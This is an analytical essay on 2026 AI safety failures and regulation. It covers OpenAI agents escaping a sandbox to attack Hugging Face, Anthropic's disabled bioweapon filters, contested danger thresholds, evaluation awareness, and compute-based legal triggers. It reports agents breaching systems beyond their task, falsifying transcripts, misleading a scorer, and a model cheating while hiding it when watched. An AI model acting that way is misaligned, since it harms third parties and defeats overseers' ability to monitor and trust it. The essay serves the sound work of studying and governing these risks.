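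The monitoring in OpenAI's plan would not have worked even if its staff had carried out the plan in full. OpenAI had never applied the monitors to these evaluations, so the agents would still have gone unobserved.

For the sandbox, the answer is probably also no. The agents escaped through flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about, and OpenAI's design had given them access to that service. In July, staff fixed the flaw they had found, as the existing approach called for, but this gained them less than two days. Better engineers might have isolated the service more strictly from the start, but they would first have had to see the agents inside the sandbox as possible attackers. OpenAI writes that the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time".

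The response to the June alarm is harder to classify. Staff broke a rule if one required them to stop an evaluation when agents took over a shared service and used it to explore the network. But OpenAI is only now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and clarifying who can stop a run, so the June decision looks more like a judgement the plan left to staff than a breach of instructions. If staff had stopped the evaluation that day and kept it stopped, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened in July. Similar models would still have been running in other evaluations that nobody monitored.

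The security-lapse reading is therefore a better explanation of why the agents had so much time than of why nobody was watching them. It also only partly fits OpenAI's remedies. Stronger isolation and overlapping controls are standard security measures, but the company is also changing how it trains models to respond to impossible tasks and to instructions from other agents. By contrast, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

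OpenAI needed only to ask what would happen if one agent left the sandbox, and who would notice. It could have done so without foreseeing hundreds of cooperating agents, just as TEPCO could have protected its pumps without believing in a 15-metre wave. By late May, agents had already reached the internet, and one of OpenAI's own teams had seen it. Still, it would be unfair to expect OpenAI to have predicted the whole episode. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, did not expect it either.

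### Anthropic's contractors

The gap in Anthropic's safeguards involved a hazard it had studied closely. Anthropic activated biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). On such platforms, paid workers talk with models and rate their answers, and developers use the results to improve the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

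Outside vendors vetted these workers. Anthropic filtered the public's requests and had reason to trust its own employees, but these workers belonged to neither group. Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

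The gap arose from a software setting meant for internal use. The setting turned off the blocking and also the recording of suspicious exchanges, so reviewers received nothing that might have revealed the problem. The flood at Fukushima similarly disabled the operators' instruments along with the equipment they needed.

Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which workers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic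 considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The result is reassuring about the 62 conversations, which staff read in full, but less so about the red-teaming group, where they read 30 of 378, about 8%. According to Anthropic, red-teaming was the job that would have given an attacker what he needed, since asking about weapons would have been part of the work. If all 30 conversations were harmless, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten of the whole group were harmful. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations. None of this is evidence that anyone misused the models, but reading the remaining 348 conversations would have taken little effort compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

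An execution error created the gap when someone applied an internal setting to outsiders, but the gap lasted because of a flaw in the hazard model. Anthropic published an assessment of its risks in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and it now admits that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Nobody had listed the contractors among the people who might misuse a model, so nobody had checked the setting. Anthropic has corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and it believes the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely.

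Anthropic had already found another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. As at OpenAI, the response could begin only after someone noticed the problem.

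### Tests in other organizations' hands

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations, where it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Members of the US Congress complained in a letter of 10 August that this had happened without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar says Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which would mean about one incident in every 47,000 runs. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) instead describes 141,006 as the number of times a model had internet access it should not have had. If the letter is right, far fewer runs may have had such access, and the incident rate among those would be higher. The office also asks in the letter whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no other incidents, and how close one of its models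 came to obtaining money.

These incidents took place in environments that other organizations ran. A developer may give outside specialists access to an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards because they can test it better than the developer's own staff. The model is then outside both the public product and the developer's own network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has asked every organization that tests models this way to commit to a set of practices. The company has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

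OpenAI has also acknowledged incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Irregular, a security-testing company. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described these incidents as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If they were separate, they and Anthropic's three incidents make it harder to blame everything on one badly configured service.

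In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about models in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to review the draft with access to internal documents, and the model's published comments describe the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

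The change was justified even if no incident came close to a catastrophe. Part of Anthropic's case for a low risk is that a model pursuing harmful aims would give itself away and that staff would then stop it. But its models had broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic did not notice until events elsewhere prompted it to look, which is direct evidence about its ability to notice. thezvi makes this point and also disputes the report's claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic analyses eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Showing that each is unlikely is weak evidence about other routes, because the company prepared for exactly those eight. thezvi adds that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm, while much of the damage at OpenAI was a by-product of agents trying to pass a test.

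Anthropic's list does include harm from models that only its staff use, and the report assesses one such model, Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. By the time of the report, the company had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

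## Danger thresholds that tests cannot settle

Even a full set of tests might not have settled how dangerous Model 2 was. By 2026 the best models passed most of the tests developers had written for certain dangers, and developers could no longer say confidently whether a model was above or below a threshold.

### How a threshold becomes a test

A capability threshold describes something a model might do, such as helping a group build a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so developers choose substitute tasks, such as questions about laboratory work, and decide what score would count as a warning. If testers have got the model to do its best, a low score is strong evidence that the danger is absent, because a model that cannot do the parts of a job cannot do the whole. A high score is much weaker evidence that the danger is present, because a model that answers laboratory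 questions well may still be unable to help someone build a weapon.

Such tests are therefore most useful for ruling danger out, but a saturated test, which the best models all pass, can no longer do that. Similarly, if the highest mark on the river town's gauge were three metres, the crew would know that the water had reached three metres, but not whether it stood at 3.1 or six.

Developers can write harder tests or run long studies with human participants, but a stronger model may be in use before the results arrive. Better measurement doesn't help if the threshold's wording allows two verdicts on the same result.

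An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Either the model's abilities had to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or, if they had passed one, the required safeguards had to be in place. Anthropic soon had models that may or may not have passed a threshold, and these fit neither condition well.

### Biology

In February 2026 Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high.

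To get better evidence, the company supported a large wet-lab trial, meaning a study in a working laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. If a trial takes nine months and a developer produces a stronger model every three, the results are for a model three generations old. A finding that the old model was dangerous would probably hold for the newer ones too. But a developer needs a reassuring result to release a model without extra safeguards, and a reassuring result for the old model would provide little evidence about the newer ones.

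Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty, including the biological-weapons classifiers it had designed against attackers with modest resources. Well-equipped groups creating new kinds of weapons were a more distant danger, and Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help them enough to matter. It rated this danger "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" and the other three risks in the same report "very low".

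In May, Anthropic changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may give relevant groups significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have struggled to reach that conclusion under the old wording.

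There is a good argument for the change. A well-equipped team gets significant help from a search engine, so the old threshold could catch models that add little danger. A shortage of specialists may be what stops such a team. But the new wording assumes that models will be dangerous mainly by replacing those specialists. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario and worries about leaving out the others. A model that helped existing specialists work much faster could add a great deal of danger and still stay below the threshold.

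### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had a similar problem with automated AI research. In March 2025 it separated two thresholds for this ability, and the lower one was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models had already reached or neared the maximum score on most of its tests of autonomous work. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

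METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. The published result would have been the same even if all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance.

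Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, so METR thought it more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey towards reassuring results. Anthropic also told employees on the form that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

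METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of science. The second piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The company had reached the right answer, but with evidence that could not have told it if the answer was wrong. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review, under an arrangement METR hoped to narrow, but it removed nothing.)

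METR also objected that the threshold could miss the danger it was supposed to detect. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, AI would not have fully automated the work, but progress might still speed up enormously.

### Measuring the pace of progress

By the time METR published this criticism, Anthropic had already changed the threshold. Version 3 of its policy, from 24 February, set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Researchers' productivity could double without capabilities improving twice as fast, for example if they write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for their experiments to run. Five weeks later, Anthropic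 specified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current rule, under which the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

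This wording is closer to the hazard than a test of entry-level work because it refers to the acceleration itself. But an acceleration takes time to detect. Suppose models normally gain 1.5 points a month on some index of ability, and any one score may be off by 3 points. If the pace doubles, models gain an extra 1.5 points a month, so the extra gain takes two months just to equal the possible error. The research behind those models took place even earlier. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

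In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2 and concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. A newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had previously solved. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench can therefore still register progress, but it measures only whether models can replace people, not whether the pace of research has doubled.

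METR then reviewed the August assessment with access to the private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold would be reached long before a catastrophe. In the scenario that most worries Anthropic, AI research accelerates itself until the effective scale of AI systems grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. A doubling of the pace of progress would be a sign that this might be starting.

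METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. In a wider assessment of the company, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi newsletter, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Cotra read that assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. An outsider who sees only public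 models could therefore apply the same rule as an employee and reach a different conclusion.

On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are consistent because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

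Allowing expectations to count was a sensible way to avoid waiting for evidence that would come too late, but it makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which an outsider would need to judge a decision based on expectations. Even with full access, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

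In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models later in November and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in these models as well.

### What counts as "Critical"

OpenAI's disputes have been more about wording. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks with no human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

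After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety advocates argued that OpenAI's models had reached this level. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that "a plain reading" put them there (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). But Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the most severe flaws might include those that give control of an operating system's core, and it was unclear whether the agents had exploited any. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level and referred to its continuing review.

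The events of July support either verdict, depending on how one reads a few phrases.

| Phrase in the definition | Why the attack might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | The flaws were serious enough to let agents out of a sandbox and into another company | The agents may not have shown that they could exploit the most severe kinds |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The agents broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face | Two companies may not be "many", and a site for sharing models may not be "critical" |
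| "novel strategies" | The agents worked out the attack themselves and divided the work | Individual steps, such as using stolen credentials, were familiar |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they needed even less direction | They had a specific hacking task and attacked in order to pass it |

The definition also refers to "the model", but hundreds of agents running on two models carried out the attack together. A reader who wants proof of every phrase can reasonably conclude that the July models did not meet the first condition. It is harder to argue that they did not meet the second, because agents planned and completed an attack on a real company with no person directing them. The main remaining doubts are whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and how new a strategy has to be.

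The verdict mattered because the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had rated one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. It never publicly placed the other, a research prototype, at Critical. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had deactivated the prototype. This removed the immediate danger from the prototype but did not change the disputed phrases.

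A similar dispute over a phrase had arisen in February. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and critics complained that the company had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. But OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to its less closely tracked research categories the year before, so critics had no agreed threshold to test this claim against. After July, Johnson argued that OpenAI could no longer use this defence, because the agents had worked independently for days.

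### The designation of Astra

OpenAI took a different approach to Astra, acting without waiting for proof. When it could not rule out the Critical level on 7 August, it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools. By that standard, the July prototype would probably have needed the same treatment, because the attack made it hard to rule out Critical ability.

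On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score could not show the limit of the model's ability, and OpenAI also worried that material from the test had leaked into its training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

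This is much stronger evidence than a saturated score, but it does not show that Astra met every part of the definition. OpenAI described attacks on a browser and an operating system, which a strict reader might not accept as "many" critical systems. The company's opening summary of the threshold leaves out "of all severity levels" and refers to a model with "the right tools and access". OpenAI seems to have asked whether Astra posed the danger that the definition was meant to capture. That is a sensible way to apply a safety rule, though it leaves outsiders with a less exact standard to hold the company to than the wording suggests.

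### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness can tell, or guess, that it is being tested. It might then do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or behave well on a test of whether it follows rules, leading developers to underestimate its abilities or how likely it is to break rules elsewhere.

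An Anthropic experiment described by thezvi in 2026 shows how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores even by cheating. It often cheated on a set of impossible programming tasks, but did so significantly less when the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating. In its written reasoning, it often explained that this test rewarded honesty. When researchers said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. The researchers had deliberately produced this tendency, so the experiment does not show how common it is in ordinary models.

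After July, OpenAI built traps based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to test whether a model would attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security limits, which may well be why. But a model that recognised the traps could also score zero, which makes the result less reassuring.

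Repeating such a test helps only if the model is sometimes fooled. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves in 56% of the tests it mistakes for real use. It then misbehaves in 5.6% of all tests, and the chance that it passes 100 in a row is 0.944¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. If the tests are so alike that it recognises every one, it will pass all 100. Making tests varied and realistic therefore matters more than running a large number of them. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether models are aligned. thezvi replies that it would undermine them most in the case that matters, where a model is dangerous.

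### Acting without a verdict

When no test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. Early safeguards are worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

A 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify precautions if the disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as they would. Nobody knows the size of that harm well, but for the disasters these frameworks address it is very large, so a developer should often act while it still thinks the danger unlikely. This is also why the "<50%" box in Anthropic's survey was so unhelpful: it covered both a 0.1% chance, which might justify carrying on as before, and a 20% chance, which would not.

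OpenAI applied the stricter controls to Astra 25 days sooner because it acted while still in doubt. Anthropic found that it could put its 2025 biological safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but OpenAI's precautions delayed its research, used a good deal of computing power, and burdened some users. The company warned that its new checks on Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, so many people who defend computer systems had to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws before attackers did.

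The necessary safeguards can also be more than one company can provide. Anthropic's earlier policy envisaged defending more dangerous models against the most capable state hackers, and the company cites a judgement by the research organization RAND that the strongest such security standard is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act as well, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". A company can decide to protect its own model because of a 5% chance of danger, but it will find it harder to persuade a rival to do the same.

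If developers can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, every new model triggers the safeguards and the threshold no longer helps decide which models need them. When Anthropic found it hard to show that a model was below its threshold for AI research, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it judged the model to be below the threshold. Its staff then had to examine how well the safeguards worked, which is often easier to test than whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still succeeded, so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

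## What AI laws and government emergency plans treat as the trigger

Lawmakers face the same problem as developers, and they usually know less about the models. A safety law or emergency plan needs a trigger, a number or event that obliges somebody to act, and choosing one involves assumptions about the hazard. For example, a legislature that regulates models above a certain amount of computing power assumes that danger rises with computing power, while one that requires a report only after an injury assumes that milder events can wait.

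As of December 2026, five government measures matter most. Two are state laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the US government reached an accord with six companies on 29 September.

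| Instrument | What brings a model or company under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published framework, a report at release, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports |
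| US executive order | A threshold on a classified test of hacking ability | Government access up to 30 days before other partners, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Nothing; it applies to the signatories all the time | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

### Computing power

California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. New York uses the same definition. In both states, a company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, but only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a safety framework.

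Both laws count the computation used in later training as well as in the original run, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

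The total does not include computing power that a model uses after training. A model can do more harm by reasoning for longer, or by running as hundreds of copies that work together, without adding to the total. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did both. The state definitions also don't mention the computing power behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses as training material. The preamble to the EU's act does include the computing power used to generate such material.

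The bigger difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it takes

10²⁶ / 6^t

That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, less than 3% of the original amount. Europe's threshold is a tenth of the American one, but at this rate the amount falls by that factor in only about 15 months.

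In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counts training operations the way the state laws do, these models are not "frontier models" under California's law and will not be under New York's. Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would still come under the EU's act.

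Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained one model above the threshold, but most of the duties apply to individual models. California requires a developer's framework to cover its frontier models, and the developer must report critical incidents that involve them. The Legislature encourages reports about other models but does not require them. Anthropic applies its own policy to its models anyway, so little may change inside the company, but the state would have less power to require this.

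The sixfold figure is an average, and abilities in hacking or biology may improve at a different pace. A leading company can also use the savings to train a bigger model, which would put it back above the line. Smaller companies that reproduce last year's abilities have less reason to do so, and their models are much more likely to fall below the line. California's legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They did not specify what evidence would show that the time had come.

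### The case for a simple number

Given the disputes over companies' own thresholds, a legislature might still prefer to count computing operations. A developer can work out how much computing power a training run will use before starting it, and the figure stays the same even if the model recognises a test. California told its Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions, to prefer ones that are simple, that companies can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify.

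These laws use computing power to select the companies that must look for danger, not to measure the danger itself, and they leave the finer judgement to each company's framework. Some error is tolerable in a filter like this if it mostly includes too much, because a company covered needlessly has to write some reports, while a missed model may get no legally required examination at all. As models need less computing power, the laws miss more of them.

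Computing power is also harder to check than defenders of the threshold suggest. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, so an outsider who relied on them could have wrongly believed that the laws covered certain models. Revenue is easier to verify. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by computing power and then switched to revenue. But revenue only indicates which companies can afford the paperwork. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but sold almost nothing does not have to write a framework.

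### Release

Frontier developers in both states must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. A large developer's report must include a summary of its risk assessments. "Deploy" means to make a model available to a third party, except "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The exception is sensible, since outside testers need access before a company can report what they found. But it seems to cover two of the settings where safeguards failed in 2026. Anthropic gave contractors access to models so that it could use their ratings to improve the models, and it gave outside organizations access for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's research prototype was even further from release, since no customer had access to it.

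The law requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of that risk, normally every three months. A faithful summary will leave out whatever the assessment missed. For example, Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms when it assessed its risks in February 2026, so a faithful summary of that assessment would not have told the state about them.

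### Would the July attack have been reportable?

California and New York law list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident." All four require a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so none applies to the July attack unless at least one of the two models involved was above that threshold.

| Kind of incident | The attack of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury | No known injury |
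| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on that scale, although the definition does include cyberattacks without human oversight |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents for days, but with no known injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

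The last category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exception probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym measures hacking and was not designed to elicit deception against the company. The argument for a report is that the agents falsified transcripts and tried to mislead a scorer that OpenAI ran. OpenAI could answer that its monitors' logs were unaffected and that escaping through a software flaw isn't deception. The argument for a report seems somewhat stronger, but it depends entirely on the deception. If the agents had broken into another company just as effectively but hidden nothing, the attack would not have fitted any of the four categories.

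California deliberately narrowed the definition: a committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". An office that had to investigate every minor incident might miss a serious one. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes a minor incident in which a Claude model, practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, where it was marked as spam. The July attack was more serious than a spam message but less serious than an injury. The threshold of 50 casualties is strict by the industry's standards, since the figure in OpenAI's framework is in the thousands.

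If the attack counted as an incident, California's law would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it after discovering it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August. New York's law was not yet in force, but its 72 hours would have ended on 23 July. That period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Neither deadline would have helped during the attack, because OpenAI did not notice it at the time.

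European rules fit the attack better. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also asks its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if no one is injured. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a lawyer could dispute whether the prototype was covered. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model also involved in the attack.

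### Secret tests and export controls

In its June order, the White House used hacking ability as the trigger. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and left the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that reaches a high level of hacking skill with a sixth of the usual training is still covered, and the director can change the threshold without waiting for Congress.

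The benchmark has the same weaknesses as the companies' tests. The best models may all pass it, or may recognise it as a test. It also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The order still ties government access to a model's release. Developers may let officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That period never begins for a model that stays inside the company. A developer can ask the government about a model still under development, but in July OpenAI had not noticed the danger, so it could hardly have raised it. The framework was also not due until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing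 AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, three months after that date, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There are reasons to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train their models to fit a published test and attackers could learn from it. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from judging whether the threshold is in the right place, or whether the best models passed it long ago.

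The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls on what American companies may supply abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

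So the American measure with the most immediate effect in 2026 was not tied to a published number. Officials who can act on their own judgement can respond within days to a hazard that no threshold covers. However, companies cannot prepare for a trigger they can't see, and the public cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or for political reasons. Like the order, the intervention concerned models headed for release to customers.

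### The September accord

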